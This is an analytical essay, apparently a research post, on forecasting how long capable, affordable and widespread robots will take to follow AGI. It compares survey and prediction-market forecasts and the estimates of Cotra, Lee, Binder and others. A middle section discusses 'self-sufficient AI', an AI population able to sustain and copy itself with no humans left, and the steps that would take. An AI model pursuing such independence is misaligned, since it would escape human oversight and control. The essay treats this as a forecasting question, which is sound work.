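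The date also depends on how AI Impacts combines the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that the analysts must fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves, and that both steps require judgement. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years ahead, and for occupations the longest was 50 years. The 2023 survey's date of 2116 is 93 years ahead, so for these respondents it depends on extending the fitted curves 43 years past the longest period they were asked about.

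Averaging the curves can also delay the combined date by decades when a large minority of respondents are sceptical, even if most expect full automation much sooner. Suppose 40% think it will take many centuries. The average then reaches 50% only at the date by which the other 60% think full automation is about 83% likely, since 0.6 × 0.83 is about 0.5.

Even the date for tasks depends on how the survey words the question. In 2023, people asked for the year matching a given probability put the 50% date 17 years away, while people asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away. AI Impacts weights the two groups equally because nobody knows which method is more accurate. This 17-year gap is longer than many of the delays forecasters hope to measure.

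### Physical tasks in the 2023 survey

The survey also covered 39 narrower tasks, at least four of them physical, with around 250 estimates for each. A task counts as feasible when "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year" if it wanted to. These are questions about C, although they assume a rich laboratory and don't otherwise mention cost, and the date can come up to a year before any robot does the task.

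Respondents gave three of the four physical tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years (by 2033): folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee, building any LEGO set from its instructions with non-specialised hardware, and beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets with a two-legged robot. They put the fourth, installing the electrical wiring in a new home, 17 years away.

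The laundry question sets strict requirements only for speed and quality. A robot could pass in one laboratory, with clothes it had practised on, and would not have to work a full shift. Holson allows ten times as long as a human takes, and Figure's test took place in unfamiliar homes. A robot could pass any one of these tests and fail the other two.

Respondents expected wiring a house to become feasible before some kinds of intellectual work. They estimated that AI would take 19 years to be able to write a high-quality machine-learning paper, 22 to prove publishable mathematical theorems, and 27 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics. A requires AI to do essentially all remote work, so these researchers may have expected robot electricians before AGI, which would make the lag for wiring negative.

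A gap of a few years between two of these forecasts may mean very little, because different people answered the questions and the formats differed. In the same survey, for example, the forecast for all tasks together was 24 years, three years sooner than for the unsolved mathematics problem. Still, the answers suggest that in 2023 AI researchers did not regard physical work as clearly the last thing machines would learn.

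### Expert panels and the start of the clock

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists. The surveys' AGI question covers mainly non-physical occupations, so the answer can serve only as A, the AGI date. Panellists who give the same date can disagree by a century about how long after AGI capable robots will arrive.

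The form of another panel question would suit robots better. Portfolio reports that the experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate is 10%. This measures how widely people use software, but the panel could ask about S in the same way, as the share of physical working hours that robots would take over.

### Two Metaculus dates, four years apart

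Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has two long-running questions about when general AI will arrive. In July 2026, the site listed median forecasts of August 2028 for the first "weakly general" system and October 2032 for the first "general" system.

The second question seems to include robotics because, unlike the first, it requires the AI, among other things, to control a robot that assembles a model. A reader could easily conclude that Metaculus users expect robots to arrive about four years after AGI.

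However, the two questions differ in other ways. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the Metaculus criteria, also requires the general system to answer questions well across many fields and to reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges use text, images and audio to try to expose it as a machine. The general system's date is when it meets the last of these requirements, which may not be the robotic one. Suppose an AI meets the weaker definition in 2028, a robot assembles the model in 2029, and an AI passes the long Turing test in 2032. The two questions then resolve four years apart, although the robot succeeded only one year after the weaker definition was met.

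Both questions also require a single unified system, wording that Our World in Data (2023) reproduces for the weaker question. For the general question, according to a passage quoted in the researcher Andy Matuschak's notes, the AI should be able to do things like report its progress while assembling the model. This requirement is meant to exclude a collection of specialised parts. Robot control is usually divided between a large model and a small, fast one, and it is unclear whether a judge would accept this as a unified system. The general question could therefore stay open for some time after robots can do the assembly.

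The history of the forecasts is another reason to doubt the four-year lag. In July 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of May 2027. Three weeks later, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of July 2032, a little over five years after the median for the weakly general system. The page of a related question by Anthony (2020) shows that the median for the general system had moved later, to June 2033, by the end of October. By July 2026 it had moved earlier again, to October 2032.

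Over the year, the apparent lag shrank from about five years to four because the forecast date for the weaker system moved more than a year later, while the date for the general system, which includes a robot, ended up only three months later. This change is small compared with the uncertainty. In October 2025, the middle half of forecasts for the general system ran from October 2028 to June 2045.

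### Why medians don't subtract

Even if the two questions differed only in the robot requirement and the same people answered both, subtracting the medians could give the wrong lag. The table shows three equally likely futures, with invented dates.

| Future | AGI | Capable robots | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early AGI | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years |
| Middle | 2030 | 2031 | 1 year |
| Late AGI | 2040 | 2041 | 1 year |
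| Median of the column | 2030 | 2037 | 1 year |

The median dates are seven years apart, but the median lag is one year, and no future in the table has a lag of seven years. The median AGI date, 2030, comes from the middle future, and the median robot date, 2037, comes from the early one.

The table is plausible. AGI may arrive before anyone has built good robot hands or cheap motors if it comes early, but if it comes late, engineers will have had longer to prepare and the lag will be short. Subtracting medians is safe if the lag is the same whenever AGI arrives, but there is little reason to expect a constant lag.

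The difference between the average dates does equal the average lag. In the table, the average AGI date is a third of the way through 2032, the average robot date is exactly four years later, and the average lag is (10 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3, or four years. However, if a forecaster thinks there is a small chance that robots will take a thousand years, that can add decades to the average, and a chance that they will never arrive makes the average infinite.

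Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts, gives averages for some of its questions. In April 2026, the average date for its copy of the general AI question was in 2036, a few years later than the Metaculus median. The two groups could still agree, because the Metaculus forecasts have a long tail of late dates, which would make their average later than their median.

The choice of the 50% mark also matters in the AI Impacts surveys. In the 2023 survey, the dates for tasks and occupations are 69 years apart at 50%, but only ten years apart at 10% (2027 and 2037). If the difference were a lag, we would have to choose between ten years and 69, and the survey provides no basis for choosing.

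Calculating a lag from two different sources is riskier still. Using Metaculus's August 2028 as the date of AGI and AI Impacts' 2042 as the date when machines do everything more cheaply gives a cost-parity lag of about 14 years, but the two dates come from different groups, who answered 19 months apart. The Metaculus date is also for a weak form of general AI that need not do all remote work.

### A robot for under $20,000

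Some platform questions are directly about robots. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new …* asks whether a robot that can learn new tasks by video will sell for less than $20,000. In November 2025, forecasters gave this a 41.9% chance, according to the page for Metaculus' *Will Tesla Bots be available to US consumers* (2024). By 21 July 2026, the forecast had risen to 74%, roughly a fourfold increase in the odds. The number of forecasters had grown from 70 to 112, so new participants may account for part of the rise.

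This question is about price, so a yes would not establish cost parity. In the earlier cost example, a $20,000 robot could still cost more than a $30-an-hour worker. A robot sold at a loss would also count toward a yes.

Unitree's G1 already meets the price limit, and Metaculus lists the many robots that cost less than $20,000 among the reasons for a high probability. The rest of the question is mostly about whether robots can learn from video, so the answer depends on how many tasks a robot must learn and how well it must do them. Forecasters also count uncertainty about the criteria as a reason to expect a yes, perhaps because they think a judge will be lenient. As a reason to expect a no, they note that people still have to control robots remotely to teach them complex tasks.

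The November 2025 page also shows two forecasts about Tesla's humanoid. The median date for it to become available to American consumers was May 2029, and the estimated chance that Tesla would mass-produce humanoids by the end of 2027 was 18%. Tesla could make the robot available to consumers while producing very few. The mass-production forecast is more relevant to S, but it covers only Tesla, and other companies could make enough robots to pass an economic threshold on their own.

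### A reliable household robot

The clearest capability question is on Manifold. *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* sets a deadline of 1 January 2030 and specifies most of what a capability date needs:

- The robot must do at least five of six complete chores: cleaning, laundry, washing dishes, cooking, looking after plants and basic pet care.
- It may fail no more than 5% of the time, where a failure is an error that a person has to fix.
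- The results must be at least as good as most people's, but the robot may take up to five times as long.
- It must work in a variety of homes and cope with pets, stairs and fragile objects.
- Independent reviews or high-quality case studies must confirm all this in real homes.

This is demanding by 2026 standards. Figure's robots failed to complete the whole task in 44% of their trials in unfamiliar homes, so failures would have to become about nine times rarer, and those trials did not include cooking or ironing. Even a 5% failure rate is far from the reliability a business might want, since a robot that does six chores a day would need human help about every three days.

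Because of the speed limit, a robot could also pass every test on Manifold's list and still be far from cost parity. If the $20,000 robot from the cost example works at a fifth of human speed, with computing at $10 an hour and supervision at $3, it costs about $78 per human-equivalent hour, more than twice as much as a $30-an-hour cleaner.

One user raised this problem by asking "For what price?" and suggested that the robot should cost no more than five years of hired help, which would have turned the question into one about P. Others replied that the question had no price limit and that nobody should add one after people had placed bets. Another user thought there might soon be one working robot in a laboratory that cost $1 million to run, with spare parts at $100,000 each. Such a robot could count under Manifold's rules, although the requirement for satisfied users makes this less clear.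 Some users took that requirement to mean that people must be able to buy or rent the robot.

The probability has moved up and down more than the evidence seems to justify. One comment describes a rise from 40% to 60%, but by 16 December 2025 it had fallen back to 49%. When a user asked why it had not risen over the past year, another answered that people's timelines had generally become longer. One user said that Figure's October 2025 video showed almost all the laundry skills, but others objected that a company can choose the tasks, train for them and film several takes.

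In the latest forecasts, the cheap robot had a 74% chance and the reliable one 49%. The first figure is seven months newer, so we can't use the difference to judge how much harder it is to achieve reliability than a low price. Neither forecast measures a lag after AGI, because both concern what will happen before 2030, whether or not AGI has arrived by then.

### Three questions that would measure the lags

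Forecasters should estimate the lag directly, as a number of years after AGI. All three questions below need the same starting point and the same physical tasks. AGI could count as having arrived when an AI with no body can do 95% of the tasks in a fixed sample of remote jobs as well as a competent employee. Researchers could draw 100 physical tasks from O*NET, the database of job activities that Binder used, in proportion to the time people spent on them in 2026.

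1. How many years after AGI will robots first be able to do at least 95 of the 100 tasks, at any cost? They must succeed in 99% of attempts, take no more than twice as long as an experienced worker, run for eight hours without human help, and work in places where they have not trained.
2. How many years after AGI will robots first do at least 95 of the tasks to that standard for no more than American employers paid for the same quantity and quality of work in 2026, adjusted for inflation? Include the market price of the robot, integration, maintenance, energy, computing and supervision.
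3. How many years after AGI will robots first do 10% of the physical work that people did worldwide in 2026? Count human-equivalent hours, and subtract the time that people spend operating and supervising the robots.

The answers would be C − A, P − A and S − A. Forecasters should be able to give negative numbers, since robots might pass the 10% threshold before AGI. For the same reason, the wages and the amount of work come from 2026 rather than the year AGI arrives. Each forecaster would give low, middle and high estimates, and a separate probability that the milestone never happens, so that a few "never" answers don't distort the rest.

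The thresholds are debatable, so it would be useful to vary them. Asking about all 100 tasks as well as 95 would show how much of the lag comes from the last five tasks, such as repairs in awkward places. The platform should also ask for P − C and S − P directly, because subtracting the median answers would bring back the problem with medians. It could also ask each forecaster for separate answers if AGI arrives by 2030 and if it arrives after 2040. If the lags are much shorter in the second case, forecasters expect engineers to use the extra years to get robots ready.

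## Published lag estimates restated under each definition

Researchers who publish their own estimates also choose their own milestones, so their figures are harder to compare than answers to one survey question. Steve Newman thinks highly capable robots will arrive within a few years of AI that can do most knowledge work. Timothy B. Lee thinks it will take 10 to 20 years to go from a working robot with human abilities to 100 million or a billion robots. Newman's period ends roughly where Lee's begins, so both would be right if robots became highly capable three years after such AI and common 15 years after that.

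### Estimates that count from AGI

Newman's estimate is close to C − A. He counts from when AI can do most knowledge work, which will be slightly before A, when it can do essentially all of it. If the gap were a year, three years by his count would be two years after A. He doesn't mention what the robots would cost or how many there would be.

Newman presented the estimate as an intuition, and his three reasons are not equally strong. Good evidence now supports the first, progress in robot software, since both specialised models and general language models have quickly become better at controlling robots. Nobody can properly test the second, that capable AI would speed up robotics, until such AI exists. The third was that investors would spend heavily once general robots looked achievable. Investors can start spending before AGI, which would shorten the lag, but hardware testing can't always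 be sped up with more money. Newman was least sure about hardware, and a serious problem there could extend the lag from a few years to many.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra said she expects AI to outdo the best human experts at every task a person can do remotely, probably in the early 2030s. She thinks that "maybe within a year, maybe within a couple years" after that, AIs could control enough robots to do all the work of making more AIs, from gathering raw materials to running and repairing the chip factories. People would build the first robot bodies for them.

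She measures the lag from a later point than A, since AI can do all remote work before it does all of it better than every expert. If that improvement took a year, her estimate would come to two or three years after A. She also measures to a much later point than Newman does, because the robots must be numerous as well as capable. She is optimistic because large models, plentiful data and imitation are helping robotics as they helped language models, but she says she is very uncertain about how hard the physical side will be.

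Binder measures from AGI and argues that AGI could run robots straight away, so C − A is close to zero in his account. He gives different times for different milestones, any of which could be quoted as his view of how long physical change will take. Robot production would reach tens of millions within a few years, and the economy's total output would take several years to double. Within a decade or so of full automation, it would be possible to give everyone the living standards of a wealthy American, which he says would require more than ten times today's physical output.

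A reader who replied to Todd's essay on robot production gave an even shorter estimate, guessing that factories could make a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). This estimate excludes the time between AGI and superintelligence.

### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra forecasts a different milestone in her essay *Self-sufficient AI* (5 January 2026). She defines self-sufficient AI as an AI population that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every person died.

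Her essay in Planned Obsolescence describes what this would take. The AIs would first have to keep their power plants and data centres from breaking down. For a while they could make more copies of themselves by rewriting their software to use fewer chips. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build new data centres and power plants. Over longer periods they would need substitutes for materials that ran short, and protection against dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

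Robots would therefore have to be capable of every physical task in this chain, and enough of them would already have to be in place. Self-sufficient AI is thus a deployment-scale milestone with an unusually long list of tasks. It doesn't require cost parity, because nobody would be left to compare the robots with human workers, so it could come before P if somebody had paid for enough expensive robots.

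Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten, by early 2036. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Lee told her that 20 years was the earliest that sounded plausible. He put the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10% and the chance of it never happening at 10 to 20%. His median was 50 years.

These forecasts count years from 2026, not from the arrival of AGI, so they don't measure how long robots lag behind AGI. Lee's median falls around 2076. The lag would be 46 years if AGI arrived in 2030 and 16 years if it arrived in 2060. Since he gives no date for AGI, we can't tell what lag he expects.

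Cotra gives a date for something close to AGI, and her two forecasts are consistent. If AI outperformed every expert in 2032 and needed two more years to automate its own production, it would be self-sufficient in 2034, within her ten-year forecast. She made the forecasts at about the same time. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, dates the podcast recording to 20 October 2025, eleven weeks before the essay.

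### The estimates side by side

In the table, "today" marks a forecast that counts from when the forecaster made it and not from AGI.

| Estimate | Clock starts | Clock stops | Closest definition | Figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang | AGI without a body | AGI with a robot body | C − A | About zero | Cost and numbers |
| Newman | AI can do most knowledge work | Robots are highly capable | C − A | A few years at most | Cost and numbers |
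| Cotra, in 80,000 Hours | AI outdoes every expert at remote work | AIs and robots do all the work of making more AIs | S − A | One year or a couple | Time from A to AI that outdoes every expert |
| Binder | AGI, which he argues can run robots | Production of tens of millions of robots | S − A | A few years | Any delay in making AGI good at running robots |
| Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence | AI has all the abilities needed to make more AI | The AI industry has widely adopted it | S − C | No more than a couple of years | Time to reach capability; all other industries |
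| Lee, in Cotra and Lee | A working prototype has human abilities | 100 million to a billion affordable, easily repaired robots | S − C | 10–20 years | Time to build the prototype |
| Todd | Robots can truly replace workers | Output of a billion robots a year | Roughly S − P | Perhaps under 5 years with converted car factories; 17 years if output doubles yearly | Time to reach capability |
| Denain and Rivière | Demand surges for cheap, capable robots | Output of 1.5–3 million humanoids a year, plausibly 5–10 million | Part of S − P | 3 years | Time before the surge; robots that build robots |
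| Forethought | AI controls robots as well as people control their bodies | The stock of robots doubles once | Part of S − C | About one year, or a few | How many robots exist at the start, and how many are enough |
| Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence | Today | Self-sufficient AI | S, as a date | More likely than not within 10 years | When AGI arrives |
| Lee, in Cotra and Lee | Today | Self-sufficient AI | S, as a date | Median 50 years; under 10% within 20 | When AGI arrives |

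Only Cotra's podcast estimate and Binder's cover the whole period from AGI, or something near it, to large numbers of robots. Both assume that AGI would quickly learn to control robots. The production models give longer or more detailed accounts of the factories, but their estimates start after the capability problem is solved.

None of these forecasters gives a separate figure for P − C, the time between the first capable robot and the first affordable one. Lee's 10 to 20 years includes it, because his estimate starts with a prototype that might cost a million dollars and ends with cost-effective robots. Todd's estimate, like Denain and Rivière's, starts with robots already cheap enough to sell in huge numbers. Adding Newman's few years to Todd's five therefore leaves out the whole cost-parity gap.

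### Two futures under three definitions

Within the same future, the length of the lag depends on the definition. In an illustrative fast future, robots become capable one year after AGI and cheaper than people two years after it. In an illustrative slow future, these events take five and eight years.

Let the deployment threshold be 320 million robots, enough to do the physical part of a tenth of the world's jobs at half human speed. Suppose that factories make 50,000 robots in the first year after cost parity. If output then grows tenfold every year, the stock reaches 320 million in 4.8 years. If output only doubles every year, it takes 12.6 years. Using the first rate for the fast future and the second for the slow one gives

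- fast: S − A = 2 + 4.8, or about 7 years
- slow: S − A = 8 + 12.6, or about 21 years

| Definition of the lag | Fast future | Slow future |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, C − A | 1 year | 5 years |
| Cost parity, P − A | 2 years | 8 years |
| Deployment scale, S − A | About 7 years | About 21 years |

In the fast future, changing the definition alone multiplies the lag by seven. In the slow future, it multiplies the lag by about four.

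A forecaster who expects the slow future and measures the lag to capability would estimate five years, while one who expects the fast future and measures it to deployment would estimate seven. Someone who didn't know that their definitions differed would conclude that the first forecaster was more optimistic about robots, although that forecaster expects every milestone to come much later.

The exact multiples depend on when companies build factories. If they were already making a million robots a year when cost parity arrived, the lag to deployment would fall to about five and a half years in the fast future and 16 in the slow one. The choice of definition would still change the lag by a factor of more than five in the fast future and more than three in the slow one.

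### Which disagreements disappear

People sometimes disagree about robots because they mean different things by AGI. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel at the DealBook conference in New York, where the moderator asked whether AI that could do everything humans can do was more likely than not by 2030. About seven of the ten panellists said yes. Eight of the ten later said AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years, so at least five must have given both answers.

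When Cotra pressed some of them, they said that AGI was a vague term and that we more or less have it already. Somebody who thinks AGI arrived in 2025 and somebody who expects it in 2032 could both expect capable robots in 2036, but the first would put the lag at 11 years and the second at four.

Lee would give a much earlier date for AI that can run an economy than for AI that can do without people. Cotra asked him about a society in which AI makes the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces do the physical work. He thought this would be possible at least a decade before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost.

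Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years from a prototype is also less pessimistic than it sounds. If output starts at 50,000 robots a year and doubles annually, the world will have 100 million robots after 11 years and a billion after a little over 14. That leaves some of the 20 years for making the prototype cheaper and easier to repair. Lee's estimate is close to Todd's 17 years with yearly doubling.

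Definitions explain little of the difference between Todd's five-year case and Lee's estimate, because both begin with robots that can do human work and end with roughly a billion of them. They disagree about whether output can grow tenfold a year or will only about double. The wartime industries that Denain and Rivière studied suggest a rate in between. If production started at 50,000 robots a year, building a stock of a billion would take a little over seven years at the growth rate of American synthetic rubber, and about ten at that of fighter planes.

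Cotra and Lee also differ on S − C, and here definitions explain only part of the difference. Cotra expects adoption to trail capability by no more than a couple of years, but only within the AI industry, which would need fewer robots than Lee's 100 million. She argues that the industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology, and that AI companies could take over suppliers that were slow to automate. But even 20 million robots would take more than eight years to make if factories started at 50,000 a year and doubled output annually. Her estimate therefore requires most of the robots to be in place already when AI gains the last abilities it needs. She expects this because she thinks earlier AI systems will have automated much of the industry by then.

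Rodney Brooks has predicted that robots in ordinary use will remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036. This conflicts with Cotra's forecast only if a self-sufficient population of AIs would need hands as good as ours. Binder's evidence about people who work with simple prosthetic hooks suggests that clumsier hands might be enough for much of the work.

### Why Cotra and Lee disagree about self-sufficient AI

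Cotra and Lee forecast the same milestone from the same starting date, but Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within 10 years, while Lee's median is 50 years. Their forecasts differ in scope, because Cotra's includes routes that barely involve robots. In her conversation with Lee, she imagined superintelligent systems directing laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Her probability for the robot route alone within 10 years may therefore be below half.

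Lee doubts that AI would discover such technology quickly. He compares robots with aircraft, which outperform birds in many ways, but no engineer can build a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. A body that heals its own cuts may be equally far beyond present manufacturing. He thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a solution, but that it might take decades.

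They disagree much less about when AI will be intelligent enough. Cotra recalled a tweet in which Lee said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. Suppose he gives this a 50% chance, a number he has not stated. If AI had those abilities by 2036 and became self-sufficient within ten years of gaining them, it would be self-sufficient by 2046, which he thinks less than 10% likely. So

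50% × (chance of a lag of ten years or less, given AGI by 2036) < 10%

The probability in brackets must be below 20%. Cotra expects a lag of only a year or two, so the disagreement remains when we measure from AGI.

Most of Lee's 50 years seems to come before mass production. If he allows 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype to a huge number of robots, about 30 to 40 years remain for building the prototype and automating whatever those robots still can't do. This subtraction is rough because his median also reflects the possibility that the milestone is never reached. But it suggests that faster factories alone would not bring his forecast close to Cotra's, and that he would have to expect capable robots sooner to agree with her.

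#### Whether the robots of 2026 count as a start

Cotra asked whether we should extrapolate if everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and production doubled every year. She pointed out that she and Lee can't agree on a trend because they disagree on whether today's humanoids count.

The forecast depends heavily on when the trend starts. If it starts with 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and output doubles every year, factories will have made about 51 million by the end of 2035. That might be enough for a modest AI population, provided the early robots could be repaired or replaced. If the trend begins only when someone builds a much better body, today's production is little help in predicting when there will be enough robots.

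Lee's concern about repairs applies even though self-sufficient AI needs no profit. Suppose a robot works for 100 hours between breakdowns, and each repair takes 20 hours of robot labour, including the work of making the parts. A fifth of all robot work then goes into repairs. If each repair takes 100 hours, the robots can do nothing except keep themselves running. Lee said weekly breakdowns would be tolerable if a self-sufficient population needed only a thousand robot bodies, but he thinks it would need far more.

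#### How many people AI would still need

Cotra suggested that millions of robots might support a reasonably large AI population with help from only thousands of people. Lee thinks it would take many more people, perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining tasks are spread all over the world.

Binder expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job with specialised machines, hire someone for the rest and then expand the whole system. This makes sense for an employer because replacing the last worker may require a much more complicated robot and save only one salary. The last few percent of the work would barely slow the economy at first in Binder's scenario, but they determine whether the AIs Cotra describes could survive without humans.

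Cotra replies that general-purpose robots will learn the remaining tasks together. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess with separate methods, but later AI systems learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time because companies trained them on a very broad range of text. She expects physical work to follow the same pattern. The comparison is fair for skills that robots can learn from shared data, but weaker for repairs where the robot can't reach the broken part.

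Lee and Cotra also discussed whether anyone would have a strong reason to automate the hardest jobs. Lee wondered whether replacing workers in a chip factory would be hugely profitable if it only saved their wages and didn't make the factory run faster. Cotra replied that AI companies already strain the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and that automation could help it build more factories. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but he still suspected that the shortage was of people with expertise that is hard to write down, which robots would not necessarily have.

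#### What kind of evidence each of them trusts

Lee describes his forecast as a strong intuition from years of writing about self-driving cars and delivery robots, which took longer than he expected. Cotra described this style of reasoning to 80,000 Hours before debating Lee, in a discussion of economic growth. People who expect slow change can find every step of a fast scenario plausible and still reject it, because earlier predictions of rapid change also seemed plausible and were wrong. People who expect fast change reply that their critics assume bottlenecks without showing that any particular one is severe enough to keep change slow.

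Lee's examples are real machines, but he admits he doesn't know exactly why sidewalk robots spread slowly, so it's hard to say whether AGI would remove the cause. Cotra explains in detail how the work could get done, but gives no case in which a whole supply chain has run without people.

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch. Cotra would push back her forecast for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated, and would like to know whether $100 million could buy a great robot hand. Lee would bring his forward if robots' cost and ease of repair improved faster than he expects, or if the number of humanoids rose rapidly even if they weren't very good. He treats humanoids as "a canary in the coal mine", because specialised machines usually leave some work for people. Cotra would also count progress by specialised machines.

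By Smart Analytics Global's count, humanoid shipments nearly quadrupled from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. Robots also got noticeably better at unfamiliar tasks. This somewhat supports Cotra's view, although few of the new humanoids do factory or warehouse work.

Cotra would like researchers to track how many people the AI industry can't do without. She guesses that the answer today is tens of millions. If it is 30 million and has to fall to 1,000, it must halve about 15 times. That means halving every eight months over ten years, or every 40 months over Lee's 50 years. After two years, the number would be an eighth of its starting level on the ten-year path and about two-thirds on the 50-year path. An early fall would not show which timeline is right, because Lee expects the first 95 to 99% of the reduction to be the easy part, and a 99% reduction would still leave 300,000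 people.
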